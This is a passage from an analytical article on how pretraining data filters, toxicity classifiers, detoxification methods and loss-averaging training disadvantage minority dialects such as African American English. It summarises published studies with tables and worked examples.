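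|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity Check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The C4 blocklist removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of the mentions of Western men. Pornography explains part of the difference, because "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, and losing those pages may do little damage. The figures also concern who a text is about, not who wrote it. A model trained on less text about women may contain less information about them without working any worse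 for female users.

The two quality filters removed far more text than the others, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 per cent of all sentences and 90.5 per cent of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55 and 69.3 per cent, respectively. Flagged sentences were therefore more likely than average to pass the quality filters. An insult in a well-edited article can look more like Wikipedia than a harmless product listing does.

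The toxicity classifiers also often flagged different sentences as harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155, but Profanity Check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that FastText did. A developer who replaced one classifier with the other would remove a largely different set of sentences.

In a follow-up study in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a pretraining filter had flagged. The sample was weighted towards sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share among all flagged sentences is probably lower. The filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a separate harm detector marked as toxic or demeaning to a group, out of 257,210 that passed all four filters in the study.

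### Average gains and group losses

Developers continue to filter data because filtering makes models better on average. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this on German, which has plenty of web text but much less than English. They started with 496 million pages and had Llama 3.3 rate a sample for coherence, information and educational value. They then trained small models to rate every page in the same way. Only 5 per cent of the pages passed all three filters, leaving 28 billion tokens.

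One model was trained on a small filtered set of pages, repeated 3.6 times to reach 100 billion tokens, and another on 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen pages without repetition. The model trained on the filtered set scored 4.89 points higher on average across six benchmarks. With models about three times as large, the lead was 5.14 points. The lead persisted when training was doubled, which took about seven passes through the filtered set. Starting with random pages and finishing with filtered ones was less effective than using filtered pages throughout.

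Strict filtering does not always work. A German set filtered by another team produced a worse model than the random pages did, which Aynetdinov and colleagues blame on the weaker models that rated its pages. The strictest set raised the score by more than 9 points on easy school science questions, but by only about 4 on predicting the last word of a story. A set filtered only for coherence did slightly better on that second test. An educational filter seems to help most with questions like those in textbooks.

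These results are consistent with the evidence that filters remove more of some groups' writing. The six benchmarks are English tests translated into standard German, so they would not show whether a model worked less well for someone who writes in Bavarian dialect. Aynetdinov and colleagues did not test for bias. Even if a benchmark included every group in proportion, its average score could hide a loss for a small group. If 1 per cent of users write in AAE, and a filter lowers accuracy by 10 points for them but raises it by 5 points for everyone else, the average still rises by 4.85 points.

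*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes building an Arabic model whose developers accept losing some useful text because filtering removes much more noise. It also reports two quality classifiers that had high accuracy on a test set but did not correctly identify a single high-quality text. Overall accuracy can hide this failure when nearly all the texts in a test are of low quality.

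Filtering could also help AAE users while widening the gap between them and SAE users. Because AAE and SAE overlap so much, a model that learns more science from SAE pages may answer science questions better in both. The tests of filters do not show whether this benefit outweighs the loss of AAE text, because they measure which pages the filters keep, not how well a model trained on those pages works for each group.

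The cut-off matters as well as the filter, because it can turn a modest difference in average scores into a large difference in how much is kept. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) follows earlier work in keeping the top 10 per cent of documents in each language. Documents in small languages are therefore not ranked against English ones, but AAE documents are still ranked against SAE documents. If scores followed a bell curve in both dialects and AAE's average were half a standard deviation lower, a cut-off that kept 10 per cent of SAE pages would keep fewer than 4 per cent of AAE pages.

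Developers might be able to keep most of the benefit with a looser filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters work by removing bad text, not because the remaining text resembles the chosen examples. The German results support this only in part. Filtering for coherence alone kept 61 per cent of the pages and produced a gain of 2.13 points, less than half the gain from the strictest set.

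Exempting AAE from the quality filter would do little harm to the average user. The classifier labels at most 0.18 per cent of documents as AAE in any of the corpora that Deas and colleagues searched. If developers kept all of those along with the top 10 per cent of everything else, the corpus would grow by less than 2 per cent. However, genuine AAE documents are hard to find because many of the classifier's matches are false.

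## Why harmful text cannot simply be cut out

Filtering out text that damages a model can put some groups at a disadvantage, because the classifiers developers use to find that text make more mistakes on some groups' language than on others'. Pretraining does not separate damaging text from the rest, and some damaging text is also useful in training.

### What the loss ignores

The loss for a token, −ln *p*, depends only on *p*, the probability the model gave that token. If training raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.5, the loss falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, whether the token completes a slur or the name of a capital city. The size of the correction does not depend on content either. A model scores every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is *p* − 1. A badly predicted insult therefore produces as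 strong a correction as an equally badly predicted fact or an irrelevant line from a cookie notice.

A language model learns to tell kinds of text apart because this improves its predictions. After three insults in a row, for example, a fourth is more likely. But the training loss does not favour polite text over abusive text. Developers have to add that preference, either by choosing what goes into the corpus or through post-training.

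### One word in three texts

HateCheck, a 2021 set of test cases for hate speech detectors, contains the harmless sentence "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful sentence "That's only natural for a queer like you". Suppose a newspaper reports that a court has fined a man for saying the second sentence to a colleague, and quotes the abuse to inform readers. A blocklist that includes "queer" would drop all three texts, and a classifier that had mostly seen the word in insults might score all three as toxic.

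A newspaper that quotes an insult mentions it without using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models often miss this difference and so flag posts that quote abuse to object to it. Explaining the difference in the prompt reduced the errors.

A careful reader can sort these three texts by their wording alone, but other cases depend on facts outside the text. "See you tonight, queers" is friendly between gay friends but could be a threat from a stranger, and a web corpus seldom records who wrote a message or for whom. Harmful text may also contain no offensive words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which might come from an older sister planning a surprise present or from an adult grooming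 a child.

The four detectors in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the detectors' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but little friendly use of slurs. If so, the error itself results from skewed data, because detectors overestimate the hostility of a group whose everyday talk is rare in the training examples.

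### Annotators and African American English

Toxicity classifiers learn from labels that people attach to texts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how these labels can penalise a dialect. In one widely used collection of 24,783 tweets, the label "offensive" correlated at 0.42 with a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English (AAE). A classifier trained on the collection wrongly classified 46.3 per cent of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. It also wrongly classified 7.9 per cent of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1 per cent of those in AAE.

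The classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. Both results are possible only if at least 87 per cent of the AAE tweets in the test were labelled "offensive", in which case a classifier could score well by labelling nearly all of them offensive. The original researchers had collected the tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database, so the AAE in the collection was far from typical. But the problem extended beyond that collection. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all the classifiers tended to label AAE as abusive more often than Standard American English (SAE).

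These comparisons assume that AAE tweets are no more offensive on average. Sap and colleagues avoided that assumption in their annotation experiment by changing what the annotators knew and leaving the tweets alone. Without information about dialect, annotators judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of cases. When the instructions gave the dialect and linked it to the writer's likely race, the figure fell to 33.1 per cent. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

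Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. According to *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. For anti-Black language, scores from Perspective API, a popular toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, were closer to those people's ratings than to other people's. In Sap and colleagues' examples, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, although AAE speakers understand the second as harmless.

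### What deleting toxic text costs

Perspective API has also served as a data filter. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For one set of models, they took a version of C4 made without its blocklist and removed every document that Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained each model further on question-answering tasks, mostly unrelated to toxicity, and compared its results with those of a model pretrained on the full corpus.

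| Documents removed | Text kept (%) | Change in question-answering score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61 | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92 | +1.7 |

Stricter filters lowered the score more, while removing the least toxic documents (last row) raised it. Longpre and colleagues caution that the losses may simply reflect the smaller amount of text. That is unlikely to explain them fully, because a quality filter that kept only 73 per cent of C4 raised the score by 1.2 per cent. Each row describes a single model, so small differences may be due to chance.

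Longpre and colleagues found that the models trained on the text most strictly filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text, but were also the worst at recognising toxicity when later trained to do so. The models that recognised it best had learned from a corpus with the least toxic documents removed. A company that filters its corpus strictly may therefore end up with a worse starting point for its next toxicity classifier.

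Irrelevant text is just as hard to identify. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that includes web pages, books, code and research papers. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2 per cent without the academic papers but fell by 5.9 per cent without the web pages from Common Crawl, probably because the web covers so many academic topics. Quality scores were an unreliable guide too. The quality filter rated biomedical and academic writing low, yet removing C4's lowest-scoring documents helped most with biomedical and academic questions. It rated books highly, but the same filtering made models worse at questions about books.

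These tests show that toxicity filtering can make a model less capable on average, but none of them compares dialects, so they don't show whether the loss is greater for AAE speakers than for others.

### Detoxified models and minority language

A developer can also leave the corpus alone and try to make the finished model less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on comments labelled as non-toxic. Two steered word choice during generation, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second language model. The last generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic.

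For the three methods that alter the model's predictions, Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including AAE tweets paired with white-aligned versions of the same content. Perplexity rose more on AAE and on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" than on white-aligned tweets. Under one steering method, it rose 2.1-fold on white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets mentioning minority identities. Under the other steering method, the gap between dialects grew steadily as detoxification became stronger. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English before treatment and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting, which no one would use in a deployed model.

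Raters who compared the models' continuations of tweets also found that detoxified models went off topic more often when the opening was in African American English (AAE). With the second steering method, raters preferred the detoxified model for staying on topic only half as often for AAE openings as for white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the toxicity data, which associate AAE and minority identities with abuse. This explanation fits what Sap and colleagues found, but Xu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. But the risk remains for any method that uses such labels to penalise a model, including post-training with a reward model trained on similar judgements.

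### Training on abuse to make it easier to suppress

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added abusive text to the training data. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity and had the models continue prompts about minority groups. The table gives the average toxicity of the continuations, as scored by Perspective API from 0 to 100. Steering here means shifting some of the model's internal numerical values away from toxicity while it writes.

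| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The difference was small after training on example answers and large after steering. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well, with losses of 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. Steering became less effective again when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training text.

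Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store rare concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts overlap. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, the rarest patterns overlapped most with others, and the overlap shrank as they became more common. If a model was trained on little abusive text, suppressing what it learned about abuse may also suppress something unrelated. That might include features of AAE, which would help to explain the damage that Xu and colleagues measured, but Li and colleagues did not test dialects. Their toxicity scores also come from Perspective API, which has known errors on AAE.

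This weakens the safety argument for strict filters, though it does not justify filling a corpus with 4chan. The toxicity that a filter prevents in the untreated model may be easy to remove later, whereas the pages in African American English that it discards by mistake are lost.

### Rewriting and labelling instead of deleting

Some developers flag harmful text without discarding it. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that the makers of Llama 3 detected toxic text, left it in the corpus and used the detections later. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took this approach further. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. A language model rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 as explanations or lessons. It turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful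 request, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong.

All the models then had the same safety training, followed by some ordinary training on mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training. Maini and colleagues counted how often each model complied with harmful requests:

- 38.8 per cent after pretraining on the raw text
- 43.8 per cent after pretraining only on texts that scored 0
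- 33.6 per cent with the rewritten texts added
- 25.1 per cent with the refusals added as well
- 20.0 per cent with the articles added too

Deleting all the suspicious text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Their complete method also inserts a warning token at random points in harmful passages. When the model writes, the program drops the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. With this addition, the model complied with 8.4 per cent of the requests.

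Rewriting harmful text can remove facts and dialects. One of the original texts is the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that people long ago "did very hurtful things", and the printed passage omits the place and the year. If the safety classifier wrongly flagged a post in AAE, the rewriting would probably turn it into standard English, and the corpus would lose the dialect just as if a filter had deleted the post.

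Labelling harmful text with a warning token keeps the original wording but can teach the model the wrong association. If the token appears too often around African American English, a model that avoids the token will also avoid the dialect. Maini and colleagues tested harmful requests, needless refusals and general ability, but did not compare dialects.

### How well current models recognise harm

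Developers have to find harmful text before they can delete, rewrite or label it. Language models are now replacing Perspective API, which is being retired. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four built for moderation on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the targeted group had judged whether the slurs were reclaimed or derogatory.

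Agreement with those judgements ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was lowest for the slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, where nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system, both given detailed definitions, were right more often than that.

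The same definitions lowered the scores of two other general models, Llama 3 and WildChat, and did not always improve judgement even where scores rose. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory uses. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, whereas Chance and Chang describe the models' basic prompt as giving no surrounding context.

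Sabadin and colleagues tested newer moderation models in 11 languages on hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3Guard, a Chinese model released in 2025. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random hateful sentence as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows native speakers' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of sentence.

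| Language | Harmless flagged, large model (%) | Hateful missed, large model (%) | Ranking, small model | Ranking, large model | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mandarin | 23.0 | 24.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| French | 30.3 | 12.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
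| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger model was much better in nine of the 11 languages but barely better in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened. PolyGuard, another moderation model, also ranked sentences poorly in those two languages, although its training data included both. The human score in French is low because annotators called 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless examples hateful.

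Sabadin and colleagues all have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, but they used public tests and published the models' answers. The moderation models were also tested on something other than their usual task of judging requests to a chatbot. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better in English. Whether they would also close the gap between languages is unknown.

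Models can already find a great deal of harmful text. PolyGuard missed only about one in 140 hateful English sentences, but it also flagged 61 per cent of the harmless ones. A developer can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Reducing both requires a model that is better at telling hateful text from harmless text. Counting only one kind of error can be misleading. Judged by wrongly flagged sentences alone, Qwen3Guard would seem to work best in Hindi, because it flags so little Hindi text, hateful or harmless.

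## Why training on an average favours the majority

Better filters might keep more of a group's text, but the group would still be a small part of the corpus. The loss is an average over tokens, so it splits into one part for each group, weighted by the group's share of the text. If a majority supplies 95 per cent of the tokens and a minority supplies 5 per cent, then:

total loss = 0.95 × (average loss on majority text) + 0.05 × (average loss on minority text)

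A change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the total, provided it raises the minority's loss by less than 0.19. As the minority's share shrinks, the same gain for the majority can outweigh a larger increase in the minority's loss. Suppose African American English (AAE) supplied 0.07 per cent of the tokens, which is its share of C4's documents according to the tweet-based classifier. Lowering the loss on all other text by 0.001 would then outweigh a 1.4 increase in the loss on AAE, enough to quadruple the model's perplexity on the dialect.

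### One answer for two groups

This trade-off matters only when the groups need different things from the same parameters. The simplest case is a model with a single parameter, *x*, that gives everyone the same answer. Suppose that 95 per cent of the training examples call for the answer 0 and 5 per cent call for 1, and that the penalty is the squared error:

total loss = 0.95*x*² + 0.05(*x* − 1)²

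The slope of this curve is 2*x* − 0.1, which is zero at *x* = 0.05. At that answer, the majority's loss is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the minority's is 0.95², or 0.9025, which is 361 times as large. The average loss over everyone is 0.0475, the lowest that any single answer can give. Training has worked correctly, since it has minimised the quantity that the developers chose.

Developers could instead give the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. The best answer would then be 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 for each group. The gap disappears, but the average loss over the actual population rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, and the majority's loss rises a hundredfold. A team that compares models by their average score would reject the equal-weight model. That average also treats group sizes as fixed, although poorly served users may leave.

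Other loss functions also favour the majority. A language model's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual answer. If *x* is the probability it gives to the answer 1, the best value of *x* is again 0.05, and the loss is 0.05 for the majority and 3.0 for the minority. With absolute error, the best answer is exactly 0, so the minority has no influence on it.

### When the model can tell the groups apart

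Language models don't usually have to give both groups the same answer, because a text tends to carry some sign of its dialect. A model that detects the sign can answer 0 for one group and 1 for the other, though a very short message may not contain one. Even when there is a sign, the model still has to learn each group's answer from examples, and it has fewer of them for the minority.

In a simple example, a dataset has 9,500 examples from the majority and 500 from the minority, and each equals the right answer plus a random error with variance σ². An average of *n* examples has variance σ²/*n*, so the minority's estimate has variance σ²/500, 19 times the majority's σ²/9,500. Its typical error is about 4.4 times as large.

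Doubling the whole corpus halves both variances but leaves their ratio at 19. Giving the minority's examples extra weight does not help either, since counting the same 500 examples several times adds no information. The model needs more examples from the minority, or it has to use the majority's examples to learn what the two groups share. The second option is realistic for AAE because it overlaps so much with Standard American English (SAE). A model can learn the shared parts from all 10,000 examples and needs the 500 only for the differences, such as the habitual "be".

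### Amplification by choosing the likeliest word

The way a program picks words can add to the skew even when the model has learned the word frequencies in its corpus exactly. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence 70 per cent of writers use "isn't" and 30 per cent use "ain't". A program that always picks the most likely word writes "isn't" every time, which raises its share from 70 per cent to 100 per cent.

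*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' work, defines bias amplification as the disparity in a model's predictions minus the disparity in its data. For the two words, "isn't" leads by 40 percentage points in the data and by 100 in the output, so the amplification is 60 points. In scoring, the measure is positive when a model wrongly gives high marks more often to native speakers and wrongly gives low marks more often to learners.

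Picking the most likely word makes sense if the aim is accuracy. It matches a random writer's choice 70 per cent of the time, whereas picking words in proportion to their probabilities matches it only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Many chatbots use a method between these two, controlled by a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of "isn't" stays at 70 per cent at a temperature of 1, rises to 84 per cent at 0.5, and approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero.

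Small corrections to the corpus may therefore have no visible effect. Raising "ain't" from 30 to 49 per cent of the examples would not change the output of a program that always picks the most likely word. But if the user's own message is in AAE, a good model may use that context to give "ain't" a probability above one half, and the program will then write it every time.

### Learning the majority first

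The examples so far concern a model that has finished learning. A minority can also lose out because the model learns the minority's patterns late, and developers may stop training before it has learned them. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse this delay in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They write the total loss as L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ is the minority's, each already scaled by the group's share of the data.

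They call a solution "stereotypical" if the slope of L₁ is zero there, so that training would stop at that point if the minority did not exist. A "representative" solution is one where the slope of the whole loss is zero. In the one-parameter example, the stereotypical answer is 0 and the representative answer is 0.05. Bachoc and colleagues prove that if the minority's contribution is small enough, each stereotypical solution has exactly one representative partner, and

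distance between the two ≤ 4τ/δ

Here τ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss, and δ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority's loss near its solutions. As the minority's share shrinks, so does τ, and the two solutions move closer together. Low variation among the minority's examples can also make τ small.

In most of the parameter space, a small enough gradient descent step on the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. The exceptions are small regions around the stereotypical solutions. Training in those regions lowers the minority's loss, but only slowly because the slopes are so shallow.

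To measure the delay, Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network with 11 million parameters, to distinguish cars from trucks when cars made up about 3 per cent of the images. They first minimised the loss on trucks alone, to reach a stereotypical solution, and then continued with all the images. On average over 30 runs, the network needed another 469 epochs, or passes through the data, to reach the representative solution. Its parameters moved by only about 0.6 per cent of their overall size. The 469 epochs measure how long the parameters took to settle, which is not quite the same as how long the network took to recognise cars.

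That starting point was also deliberately chosen to be unfavourable. From a random start, the network classified 99 per cent of all the images correctly after about 100 epochs but needed about 140 to reach 99 per cent on cars, the minority class. A developer who stopped training when overall accuracy reached 99 per cent would have stopped about 40 epochs too early for cars.

The delay was longer when the minority was smaller. In a test with ten kinds of image, Bachoc and colleagues cut one kind from 5,000 examples to 50. Accuracy on that kind took 145 to 450 per cent longer than overall accuracy to reach 90 per cent, depending on the network. The relative delay was shortest for the largest network and longest for the smallest.

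These delays concern accuracy on the training images. More training may help the minority less on new examples. In another of their experiments, a model built from decision trees learned to predict income from census records, with high-income women, 3 per cent of the data, as the minority. Over a long training run, its accuracy on those women rose from 55 to 85 per cent in the training data. On new records it rose from 53 to 60 per cent early on and then stopped improving. The later training probably fitted details of the particular women in the sample, because the model had few examples to generalise from.

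### Model size, regularisation and shared models

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, measure errors on new examples throughout. They compare one model trained on both groups with two separate models, one for each group:

amplification = (gap in error between the groups with a shared model) ÷ (gap in error with separate models)

A value above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap. This use of the term differs from the one that compares a model's output with its data, because some groups are harder to predict than others even when each group has its own model.

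The theory covers ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training sample. Subramonian and colleagues also passed the features through a random transformation whose size they could vary. This size was a simplified stand-in for the size of a neural network.

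In one test, sharing a model could widen the gap between groups even when each supplied half of the data. The groups differed in how their features related to the right answer and in how much those features varied, so equal amounts of data did not make them equally easy to serve. A corpus with as much African American English as Standard American English might also produce a performance gap.

The effect of regularisation depended on the size of the model. Sharing generally widened the gap when the model had more parameters than training examples, and more so with a weaker penalty or longer training. It generally narrowed the gap when the model had fewer parameters than examples. With a strong penalty or very short training, the ratio stayed near 1. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding amplification.

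This seems to contradict the advice from Bachoc and colleagues, who recommend larger networks and longer training, but the two studies measured different things. Longer training helps a model catch up on the minority examples it has already seen, but it can also make the model fit those few examples too closely and do worse on new ones. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee good service either, because a model that has barely trained performs similarly for both groups, having learned little about either.

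When the minority's data contained features absent from the majority's, some of the gap in error could remain however large the model was. A construction that occurs only in AAE is loosely comparable to such a feature.

Training one model for everyone can also help the worse-served group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5 per cent of the red ones and 25 per cent of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour had very different error rates, because the green network learned from much noisier labels. A single network had similar error rates on both, because what it learned from red digits also applied to green ones. Similarly, a model trained on a corpus with little AAE may still do better on AAE than one trained only on that small amount.

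### From images to language models

The results for cars and trucks don't transfer directly to dialects, because "car" and "truck" are labels the network has to predict, while dialect usually affects how the input is worded. Pretraining also goes through most web text only once or a few times, so training for hundreds of additional epochs is rarely practical. Some of the results still have counterparts in language models.

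The delay is one of them, but it depends heavily on the optimiser, which is the rule for turning the slope of the loss into a change in the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the slope. If each group had its own parameter, the error remaining after *t* steps would be:

remaining error = (1 − απ)^*t* × starting error

where α is the step size and π is the group's share of the data. With α = 1, a group with 95 per cent of the data has only 5 per cent of its error left after one step, and a group with 5 per cent of the data needs 59 steps to get there. A much larger step would make the majority's parameter unstable. Adam, the optimiser behind many language models, rescales the step for each parameter, which largely cancels the effect of π.

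In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 and found that gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, so the failure noticeably affected the average loss. Slow learning on a single group with 1 per cent of the data would hardly affect it.

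*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of majority and minority losses to several optimisers. It derives upper limits on how long training can keep favouring the majority. If the minority's influence on the loss falls to a tenth of what it was, the limit rises about a hundredfold for gradient descent but about tenfold for a simplified form of Adam. These limits are worst cases and do not prove that Adam is faster on every problem.

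Lezane and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2, treating the rarest 5 per cent of tokens as the minority. With gradient descent, the loss on those tokens rose throughout the experiment while the loss on the majority fell. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, and with a newer optimiser called Muon, the loss on the rare tokens rose at first and then fell. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that, in a test of factual knowledge, a model trained with Muon learned rare facts nearly as well as it could within 5,000 steps, while one trained with Adam still did worse on rare facts than on common ones.

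A better optimiser may shorten the minority's delay in absolute terms without removing it. Bachoc and colleagues tried AdamW on their image task, and at the most extreme imbalance the model still took 220 to 465 per cent longer to learn the minority than the whole dataset.

Rare tokens only partly represent a dialect. Words such as "finna" are similar to rare tokens because they seldom occur outside AAE. But "be" is one of the most common words in English, and only its habitual use is rare. An optimiser that speeds up learning for rare tokens might help less with a rare use of a common token.

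Limited capacity also constrains language models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30 per cent or less of the training text, but about 80 per cent of them when biographies made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times.

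Gu and colleagues explain this by how a model of limited size can best reduce its average loss, which is to use each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. When the biographies make up less than a certain share of the training text, capacity always reduces loss more elsewhere. This threshold is lower for larger models. Repeating fewer facts more often, or stating them more compactly, also helped models learn them from a small share of the text.

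Biographies are an extreme case, because a model has to memorise each one separately, whereas one grammatical rule covers many sentences. However, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, which does follow a rule. An AAE sentence consists mostly of words and structures that the model has to learn for SAE anyway, so the additional capacity needed for AAE may be small. The threshold could matter more for a language such as Tamil, which has no close relative in the corpus.

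The results of Subramonian and colleagues are the hardest to apply to language models. They found that sharing a model tended to narrow the gap when there were fewer parameters than training examples. By a rough count that treats tokens as examples, pretraining usually meets this condition, but post-training on a few thousand examples would not. Their theory also assumes a linear model and data close to a bell curve, and they warn that amplification may arise differently in nonlinear networks.

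### The dispute over data and design

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that attributing a model's bias to its corpus, as many researchers do, overlooks the choices made by the people who design and train models, and lets them treat the harm as someone else's responsibility. These researchers propose a better corpus as the cure, but rebalancing a dataset requires developers to know in advance which groups are at risk and to label every example accordingly, which Hooker argues is rarely feasible for large collections of text or images.

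Hooker's main evidence is that some techniques widen gaps while the data stay the same. Developers can protect privacy by limiting the influence of each training example and adding random noise to the updates. In work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that Hooker cites, these measures reduced accuracy more for people who tweet in African American English than for others. Compressing a network so that it takes less computing power to run also harmed rare groups disproportionately. Stopping training early can do the same, because networks learn under-represented features late.

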